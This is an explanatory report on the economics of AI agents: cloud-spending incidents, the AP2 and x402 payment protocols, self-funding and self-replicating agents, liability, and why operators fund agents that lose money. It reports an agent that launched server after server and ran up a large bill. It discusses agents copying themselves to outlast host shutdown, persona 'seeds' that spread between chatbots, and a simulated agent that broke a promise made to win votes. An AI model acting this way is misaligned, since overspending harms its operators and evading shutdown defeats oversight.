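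In May 2026, an operator lent an agent a key to an AWS account without setting an effective spending limit. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) reports that the operator told the agent to join and index DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided to use five servers with 48 virtual processors each. It then ran its setup instructions repeatedly and created another set of machines each time.

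The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. Someone claiming to be the operator then asked the network's mailing list for donations, and the network adopted a rule that only real people could take part.

A budget alarm would probably not have helped much, because AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can be 24 hours old. If the agent spent at an even rate, it spent about $272 an hour, so an alarm set at $100 could have arrived thousands of dollars too late. The delay also makes stolen keys expensive. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that usually paid $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day after thieves took its keys.

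Limits work better when they block the action itself. An operator can give the agent an account that cannot start large servers, or a key that expires after a few hours. AWS also records when a new server starts within minutes, so an alert on that event gives the operator time to intervene.

### Permission to buy: Google's AP2

Spending limits don't record what the operator wanted the agent to buy. If an agent orders the wrong thing, the customer, the shop and the bank may disagree about who authorised it. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide evidence in these disputes. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins, as Nawrocki reports in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (2026). Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, writes that today's payment systems are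 designed for a human to be present at checkout.

AP2 uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of permission. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two versions of the process. When the person is present, they approve the final purchase on a screen. When the person is away, the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One states what it may buy, and the other states how much it may spend and by which payment method.
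2. A screen that no AI model is allowed to control shows the mandates to the person, who signs them. They name the agent's own cryptographic key, so other software can't use them.
3. The agent chooses a product, and the merchant sends back a signed checkout with the details and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which apply only to that checkout.
5. The company that holds the person's payment details compares the purchase with the limits the person signed. If it complies, the company gives the agent a credential for the payment.
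6. The agent passes the credential to the merchant with the checkout mandate. The merchant makes its own check, takes the payment and returns a receipt.

The agent may not reuse an open mandate unless the first purchase was rejected. This rule would stop it from buying five copies of something when the person wanted one. It would do less to prevent a bill like the one in May, because a mandate approves a price known in advance, and a cloud company charges for use after the customer signs up.

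AP2 still depends on a person with a bank card or another means of payment, but it lets the agent shop while that person is away.

### Paying from a wallet: x402

An agent can do without a bank account by using a wallet, software that holds the cryptographic keys to coins. Any program can generate a pair of keys without anyone's approval. The agent can then pay in a stablecoin, a coin designed to stay at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The most common choice is USDC, issued by the company Circle.

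The crypto company Coinbase introduced the x402 protocol in May 2025 so that software could make such payments while requesting a web page or a service. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web had set aside but which websites hardly used. Coinbase describes a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a set of market prices.
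2. The server replies that it requires payment, and gives the price, the address to pay and the coins it accepts.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server sends the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks whether the payment is valid.
5. If it is, the server does the work.
6. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the server sends the agent the result.

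According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that supports the protocol, the buyer needs only a wallet, not an account or password, and the facilitator never holds the money. The facilitator also pays the blockchain's fee, so an agent can spend a tenth of a cent at a time. In *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, Grigera Naón (2026) reports that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, were below 10 cents. A 30-cent card fee would raise the cost of a 10-cent purchase to 40 cents.

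Someone, usually a developer, still has to put the first funds in an agent's wallet as an allowance. The analytics company Chainalysis found that around 90% of the active wallets that qualified for its comparison received another deposit within 30 days. It sees this as a sign that people use agents for ongoing work. The repeat deposits also suggest that many agents depend on top-ups, although some could be money the agents earned.

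### How much of the traffic is real

Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026. This count is a poor measure of how much agents buy, because anyone can produce payments almost for free. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million of them and calculated that reproducing them all would cost about $356,000 in blockchain fees, or a quarter of a cent each, which the facilitators would pay.

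Ling and colleagues found that in 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed circle of wallets. Another 64% took place between wallets with a common source of funds or other signs of a link. One operator put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to the operator's own address. About 98% of the money that reached this address returned to its source. The other 15% of payments went to someone outside a linked group. Some of the internal payments may reflect genuine business, since a company that manages wallets for its customers can leave a similar trail.

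In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026), of the analytics company TRM Labs, tried to separate agents from ordinary automated scripts. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. A payer then had to make small payments of varying size to count as a possible agent. A stricter test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or purchases from more than one seller. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives another adjusted total.

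| Estimate | Coverage | Payments | Value before screening | Value after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Between $0.19 million and $20.3 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million, including $0.15–1.9 million that looks like agents' spending |
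| Visa | Since May 2025 | 109.6 million | – | $15.0 million |

The range in the first row is wide because Ling and colleagues could connect only $187,861 of the independent payments to a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. The rest may include payments for private services and payments with no sale behind them. Hodge's tests could miss an agent that buys the same service at the same price every day. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) also points out that an x402 payment looks like any other authorised USDC transfer on the blockchain, which leaves some uncertainty about which payments to count.

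Hodge estimates that agents move about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402, enough to cover the bills of five to eleven copies of the invented business. An agent hoping to sell services to other agents therefore has a tiny market. Ling and colleagues found 811 payment addresses behind the 25,163 Base services in the catalogue, 624 of which had received a payment. Their median total income was $3.96, and only 97 had taken in $100 or more.

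### Conway's Automaton

Automaton is free software for running an agent that pays for its own computer. Conway Research, which publishes it, describes the agent as self-improving and self-replicating, with "No human operator required," and warns, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." A person downloads and starts the program. The agent can then rent a machine from Conway Cloud, and it has to earn enough to keep it.

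If an Automaton's model cost $1 an hour, as in the invented business, and its server cost $30 a month, $100 would keep it running for four days with no income. Earning $3.96, the lifetime income of the median x402 seller, would add nearly four hours.

Nobody appears to have published measured earnings for Automatons, and outsiders would find them hard to work out. Every payment from a wallet is public, but the record doesn't show what kind of software controls the wallet. Owners can declare their agents in a public register called ERC-8004, but Hodge notes that most don't and that nobody verifies the declarations.

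The agent also depends on people who never deal with it directly. In an update to the project's description, its creator wrote, "I bought more baremetal servers for Conway Cloud". Somebody has to own those machines, pay for their electricity and connect them to the internet. An Automaton may avoid opening an account with a large cloud company, but whoever owns its server can still stop hosting it.

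### Who owns the money and who is liable

An agent with the keys to a wallet can spend the coins in it, but they legally belong to a person or organisation, usually the operator. Qu and colleagues write that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. Truth Terminal's wallets, for example, have a foundation and human custodians.

A company can own property, and an agent can make the company's decisions, but the agent can't be its legal owner. Xu notes that even shell companies and trusts depend on human directors or beneficiaries. The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way round this in the United States. A person would set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that makes the company follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. Other lawyers doubt this would work, and many states dissolve a company that has had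 no members for some time, often 90 days.

When an agent does harm, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed about a fare. Qu and colleagues recount that in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to go ahead against the developers of an AI chatbot, though the decision didn't establish that they were liable. Responsibility could fall on the maker of the model, the developer of the agent's software or the operator. The operator is often the easiest to find because the accounts are in their name.

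If an agent outlasted its operator, it would be harder to hold someone liable for the harm it caused. One proposal is to give such agents a limited legal status, so that victims could sue them and courts could fine them. The law could also require them to carry insurance. These measures would provide money for compensation, but they could let people avoid paying for harm they caused. If an agent with $300 in its wallet did $50,000 of damage, its creator could argue that the agent was liable and keep the profits from its earlier jobs. Qu and colleagues prefer to let courts freeze or seize the agent's money while still holding liable anyone who helps deploy it or benefits from it.

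### Why a host can stop an agent that has money

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At the first level, a sponsor pays for the agent and can stop it by ending the program or withdrawing its passwords. Almost all the agents in the experiments were at this level. At the second, the agent controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs. At the third, it can also restart on another machine with its memory, instructions and wallet keys. At the fourth, it can change its methods and its own code when a platform changes its rules or a source of income ends.

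An agent at the second level could have a million dollars in its crypto wallet and still stop running as soon as its host switched off the server. A host might do this because of a complaint, a court order or a breach of its terms. The company that supplies the model could also stop the agent. The leading models run only on machines that their developers control or approve, so an agent that moves to a new server can't take its model along. It could use an open model, which anyone can download, but it would then have to rent a much more powerful machine.

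Agents at the third level try to solve this by copying themselves. The group survives if new copies start faster than hosts remove old ones. For example, a group of ten copies that starts three new ones a day will grow if hosts remove two a day, but will be gone in ten days if they remove four.

This calculation assumes that hosts remove copies one at a time, but copies are likely to share a payment method, a supplier or recognisable code, so a company that identifies one could remove hundreds together. Each copy also has to pay its own bills. If one agent loses $100 a month, ten lose $1,000, so copying an unprofitable agent only uses up the money faster.

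RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, separately tested the skills a model would need to copy itself, including obtaining money and computing power. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind Anthropic's first office shop, did best. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, it was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent cloud servers, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that kept running reliably.

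Ten attempts is generous, since a company may block a customer after one failed identity check. But the models are more than a year and a half old, and current ones are much better at long technical tasks. Greater skill doesn't give an agent a genuine passport, though it might help the agent deceive a company or persuade a person to open an account for it.

Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-sustaining agents rarer but can't rule them out. An agent can spread its copies over several hosts and countries, and some services already sell model use and cloud computing for cryptocurrency. They add that a blockchain's own rules don't let anyone disable a wallet. This gives agents limited protection, because Circle can block an address from moving its USDC, and USDC made up 99.6% of the value that Hodge traced through x402.

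Copies and their creator could divide income in three ways. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, the creator gets nothing and can't stop the copies by withdrawing their money. If all the copies use one wallet that the creator also controls, the creator can take the profits or cut off the funds. The third way works like a tax: a copy might keep the first $1,000 in a private wallet and send half of anything above that to a wallet it shares with the creator, so a copy with $1,400 would send $200.

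Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the creator to appear first. They also think some people would release fully independent agents as experiments, without expecting anything in return.

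## Why operators keep funding agents that lose money

Most agents that have run a real business lost money after compute costs, and their operators covered the losses. Doing this for months can still be reasonable, because the operator may get the money back in ways that don't appear in the agent's accounts.

### What a loss can buy

A company that studies agents can learn from a business that fails. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' online test lost $2,742 before the cost of tokens, about what an engineer earns in a week at $70 an hour. AI developers pay Andon Labs to test their models, and they can learn as much from a loss as from a profit.

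Other operators hope that the agent will make a profit later. Soon after their San Francisco shop opened, Andon Labs' founders told KTVU that they expected AI models to improve. If the shop's cash kept falling by $8,000 a month, keeping it open for its three-year lease would use up $288,000. If the chance of success were one in four, a successful shop would have to be worth about $1.15 million at the end of the lease to justify that cost.

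An operator who expects better models could wait to open the shop until those models exist. The hope of later profit therefore justifies funding losses now only if starting early gives the operator something a latecomer can't get, such as regular customers or experience of what goes wrong.

An operator can make money much sooner from a coin. Andy Ayrey's own holding of GOAT was worth about $375,000 on paper within two weeks of the coin's launch. An operator with such a holding can profit even if the agent has no income, but has to sell before the price falls.

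Some people pay for the entertainment. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, with AI agents and made it the subject of the second season of his podcast, *Shell Game*. The agents' mistakes are good material for a show like that. Private operators get only their own enjoyment for their money. The hobby agent that spent $2,370 and earned $50 in 79 days cost nearly $900 a month, which is a lot for a hobby. An average iLands agent uses about $7 of computing a month, less than many streaming subscriptions.

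### Publicity and research at Andon Labs

Outsiders most often suggest that operators fund these agents for publicity. Andon Labs is the best test case because it has run so many of these businesses. Barmann wrote in August 2026 that the company's shop had no clear purpose "beyond as a marketing tool", and admitted that covering it served the company's interests. On its home page, Andon Market advertises that it appeared on the front page of The New York Times, and lists coverage by USA Today, NBC News and a local television station.

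Andon Labs' founders give a different reason. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), they say that they don't want a chain of AI-run shops and that such businesses are coming whatever they do. technews reports that the original vending simulation grew out of tests for dangerous abilities. The company's main worry was that an AI with bad goals could earn money and use it to pursue them. Co-founder Lukas Petersson has also said that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, which is a reason to study how an AI manager treats its staff before many people work for one.

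Andon Labs now has a product to sell to people who read about its shop. In September 2026, five months after the shop opened, it announced Pion, the platform that runs the company's own businesses. Slashdot quotes the company as saying that customers can hand a business over to agents with email, a phone, banking and a web browser. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs says it is meant to allow experiments in far more fields than the company could cover itself. The menu on Andon Labs' website lists Pion first, including on the page that reports 15 losses out of 15.

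Andon Labs says in its Y Combinator profile that it aims to launch and scale "autonomous organizations" and that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." According to a recruitment page on Y Combinator, by 2027 the only software people will need around AI models will be the kind that keeps them safe. If that is right, a company with years of practice at controlling agents would have a valuable product. At a hypothetical price of $500 a month, 16 Pion customers would bring in $8,000 a month, enough to offset the fall in the shop's cash.

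Publicity can't explain Andon Labs' early funding. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, took the company on in the winter of 2024, before it had a vending machine or a shop. Y Combinator's standard investment was then $500,000. It is unclear how much the later coverage has helped Andon Labs raise money. Axios reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs will cover the shop's rent and operations for three years. But Axios also calls Andon Labs an arm of Anthropic, although the company has its own founders and an outside investor, so Anthropic's share of the bill is uncertain.

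Andon Labs' choices fit a mixture of marketing and research motives. If it were interested only in marketing, it probably would not have published so many of its agents' failures or begun with a simulation that few people outside the field would read about. But it would have had less reason to rent a shop on a busy street if it were doing this only for research, and it might also have paid for a similar shop with a human manager as a comparison.

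Research and publicity are also hard to separate as motives for a company that sells tests of AI. Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with the founders, points out that Andon Labs had the only outside evaluation with its own section in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model. That section presented a research result and also advertised the company to the right customers. The motives will be easier to tell apart when journalists lose interest in the shop, because research would then be Andon Labs' only reason to keep paying for it.

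### Guides, hosting and agent kits

Smaller sellers also use a working agent to advertise something else.

| Seller | What its agents do in public | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Light Anchor | Run online shops | A benchmark of how agents handle advertising |
| AO | Built Theme Builder, a design tool | A platform for running a company with agents |
| Jon Axel Sunnehall | A "live build" described in daily posts | A £49 guide |
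| build or die | Sell small data services | Hosting for agents |

Light Anchor asks visitors to buy from its shops, but also expects the shops' records to be useful for targeting customers and simulating markets. Even a sale that loses a few dollars adds to those records. AO's *Run your company with autonomous AI agents* presents Theme Builder as proof that seven agents can build a product with no employees and about one human decision a day. A finished product is good evidence that the agents can work together, but not that anyone buys what they make.

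An operator needs to sell very few copies of a guide to pay for the agent it describes. Sunnehall, who founded an automation company, sells his guide in parts over several months, with 30 days of posts for members. If such a project spent £500 on tokens and the agent earned nothing, about a dozen sales at £49 would cover the cost after the sales platform's fee. The operator could then truthfully say that the project made money. Buyers who want to copy the project need to know how much of that money came from the agent's work and how much came from selling the guide.

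Like Polsia, these sellers can do well even if their agents lose money, as long as customers think their own agents might be profitable.

### Attachment

Users can also become fond of a model and pay to keep it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

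In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. With several hundred million people using ChatGPT each week, that could still have been hundreds of thousands. Users organised a second campaign, with petitions and posts under the tag #keep4o, but OpenAI retired the model anyway.

The campaigns are only indirect evidence about agents, because GPT-4o in ChatGPT was a chatbot and did not run a business. But an agent needs far fewer admirers to keep running. One person can keep an average iLands agent going indefinitely for $7 a month, while OpenAI has to decide whether a large group of users justifies the cost of maintaining an old model.

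Adele Lopez described a stranger form of attachment in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong. She read public posts by people whose chatbots had taken on lasting personas, which often had names and talked mystically about spirals. Most cases involved GPT-4o, and they became much more common from about April 2025. Some users published manifestos that the personas had written, or campaigned for AI rights. They also shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot.

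The posts are public, so other people can check that users spread this material. Lopez's explanation is more speculative. She compares the personas to parasites, arguing that a persona that leads its user to post seeds will appear in more conversations than one that doesn't, whether or not the model has any aim. Her evidence can't show how often this happens, because people who post about their chatbots are an unusual group and their private conversations are mostly unavailable.

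It is also hard to tell whether similar personas were copied or arose independently. If GPT-4o tended to produce spiral mysticism for anyone who asked about its inner life, thousands of similar personas could appear without any being copied from another. A researcher could test this by giving some users a seed and others an ordinary prompt on the same subject, then comparing the resulting personas. If both groups got the same persona, the seeds would matter little.

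### Budgets that drain

Some operators give an agent a budget that runs down, and the agent stops unless it earns more. iLands and Conway Research's Automaton both work this way.

The hosting platform build or die has made the rule its main selling point. According to the platform's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups*, an agent pays for its model and its machine from a deposit, and can sell services through x402. When the deposit runs out, the agent stops. If its owner doesn't add money within 24 hours, the platform deletes the machine and turns the agent's profile into a memorial.

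The platform publishes figures for its eight highest-spending agents. Over 37 days, they spent $51.73 in total, or about 17 cents a day each. They sell things like cryptocurrency prices and summaries of blockchain records, mostly for a cent a call.

Their income can be estimated from the deposits. Seven of the eight deposits are slightly above $15, and for the three agents whose calls the platform also lists, the excess matches one cent per call almost exactly. For example, the agent with 20 calls has a deposit of $15.20. If all of the excess is income, the eight agents earned $1.02 in total, about 2% of what they spent.

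At their current rate of spending, $15 lasts nearly three months, so these agents have not yet run out of money. The platform build or die argues that the threat of running out makes agents finish work faster, because agents without a limit keep rechecking and summarising. This is plausible, since agents in other tests often wasted tokens, but the platform offers no comparison of agents with and without a limit. The agents' earnings suggest that the threat has not led them to find many customers.

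The rule formally requires an agent to earn enough to continue, but with the 24-hour rescue, it continues in practice if its owner decides to add money. An owner may do that because the agent is useful, funny or only $5 short of another month.

### The energy experiment

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) describes an experiment on agents that needed a limited resource to continue. The experiment used 24 small simulated worlds, each with six agents and a limit of 25 days. Half the worlds used GPT models and half used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

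Each agent began with 38 units of energy. It lost 3 units a day and 0.08 each time it called its model, and it stopped permanently at zero. Agents could create new energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three puzzles were available each day, with rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could also talk in public or private, hold elections and give one another energy. Zhang and Shang didn't tell them to trade, cooperate or keep promises.

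In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, the agents made 86 transfers of energy. In 34 cases the recipient had too little energy to cover the next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after the charge. Some transfers were loans that the borrower returned within a day. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers, although their agents had the same tools.

The agents could not support themselves. They earned 944 units by solving 62 puzzles but spent roughly 3,840 on daily charges and model calls. Their earnings covered about a quarter of that spending, and almost all the rest came from the energy they started with. Agents lasted an average of about 11 of the 25 days.

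The agents were less equal when their leader controlled who got work. Agents elected a leader in all 12 of these worlds. In half of them the leader decided which agents got the puzzles, and in the other half a computer assigned the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality as the average of two Gini coefficients, one for access to puzzles and one for energy, where zero means that every agent has the same amount. The average was 0.085 higher when leaders assigned the puzzles. Those leaders gave themselves more of the work, but there were also fewer days when nobody got any.

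The agents also made political deals. One promised another a puzzle in return for its vote and won the election, but then gave the puzzles to three other agents. It later admitted that it had broken its promise.

### What the threat of stopping changed

To test the effect of the threat, Zhang and Shang changed one feature at a time in groups of four worlds. In one group, they removed the sentence telling the agents to survive but kept the energy rules. The agents gave slightly more help to those about to run out of energy, and all of them still stopped before the end. In another group, energy still appeared on the screen, but running out had no effect. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to one, and rescues of agents about to run out fell from 12 to none.

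This is good evidence that a draining budget affects agents more than a sentence about survival does, but weaker evidence of a drive to survive. An agent has no reason to give energy away when energy has no use, so the design partly caused the fall in transfers. An agent trying to solve puzzles also has a practical reason to avoid stopping, whatever it was told about survival.

The two model families behaved very differently. GPT agents accounted for 39 of the 40 lost transfers and all 12 lost rescues. The DeepSeek agents had hardly helped one another before. When energy stopped mattering, the DeepSeek agents made many more promises about access to puzzles, while the GPT agents made about as many as before. With only two worlds per family in each group, these differences could be partly chance, but they make it risky to generalize about how agents respond to a draining budget.

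Agents still competed when they couldn't run out of energy. The four worlds without that threat had 89 contested elections, and some agents went longer without work than in the matching worlds. Removing the threat would therefore not necessarily make agents less competitive. The experiment included no humans, so it can't show whether a shrinking budget makes an agent more likely to beg, flatter or mislead the people who might pay.

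### The selection argument

Money can shape which agents exist even if no agent plans for it. Few agents earn enough to pay for copies of themselves, so the usual version of this idea, in which the copies that earn the most make further copies, rarely applies. But an agent that attracts attention or loyalty can get money from people, and its traits could spread in the same way, whether or not it is useful.

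Suppose 100 operators each run one agent. Ten agents are charming, and each month 80% of their operators pay for another month. The other 90 are dull, and 50% of their operators pay for another month. The ratio of charming to dull agents then grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, every month. After six months, charming agents have gone from 10% to 65% of the agents still running.

However, only about four of the 100 agents are left by then. Selective funding removes dull agents faster than charming ones, but it doesn't create new charming ones. Charm spreads only if people start new agents that resemble the survivors, or developers train new models to behave like them.

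The argument therefore depends first on agents differing in ways that affect their funding, which is the easiest part to support. Andon Labs' four radio hosts had the same instruction, but the most popular had more than four times as many listening hours as the least popular. The GPT and DeepSeek agents in the energy experiment also behaved differently under identical rules.

The argument also assumes that people fund agents for reasons other than usefulness. Truth Terminal is the clearest example, and the GPT-4o campaigns show that some users will defend a model because they like its manner. But many operators still care about usefulness. Companies that use agents to write software want the software, and most of them would switch to a better model without regret. The argument therefore applies mainly to agents that depend on fans, donors or hobbyists.

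There is much less evidence that funded traits carry over to later agents. People do copy successful agents. After Truth Terminal, developers launched many others with coins attached, and the users Lopez described passed seeds to strangers. El and Zou also showed that training a model on an audience's choices makes it better at winning over that audience. But nobody appears to have followed a trait through several generations of agents and shown that it became more common because people paid for it. Developers can also withdraw a model whose traits people like, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o.

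### Whether the novelty wears off

This funding may not last, because operators and audiences can get bored. Donations in the AI Village fell by about three quarters between its two fundraisers, and the GOAT token lost more than 90% of its value. Thirteen days after Andon Market opened, Luna, the agent in charge of it, wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that "the novelty brings people in once."

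Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months Anthropic's office vending machine was doing so well that "it started to become a bit boring". Andon Labs kept spending money on agents, but on new kinds of project each time. It opened a shop, a café and radio stations, and then had agents start 15 businesses at once.

The selection argument is much weaker when agents get funded through attention, because a trait that attracts money by being new loses its value as it spreads. Another operator can copy Truth Terminal's jokes, but they will no longer be new to the audience. Constant demand for novelty would keep money flowing to agents in general without favouring any particular trait for long.

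Unlike the other reasons for funding an agent, loyalty can grow with time. A user who has talked to the same persona every day for a year has more to lose than one who met it last week, and a new user can feel the same attachment to a copy of that persona. If funding is selecting which agents survive, this is more likely among cheap companions with one devoted user each than among famous agents that run shops. Those companions are also the hardest to study because most never appear in public.
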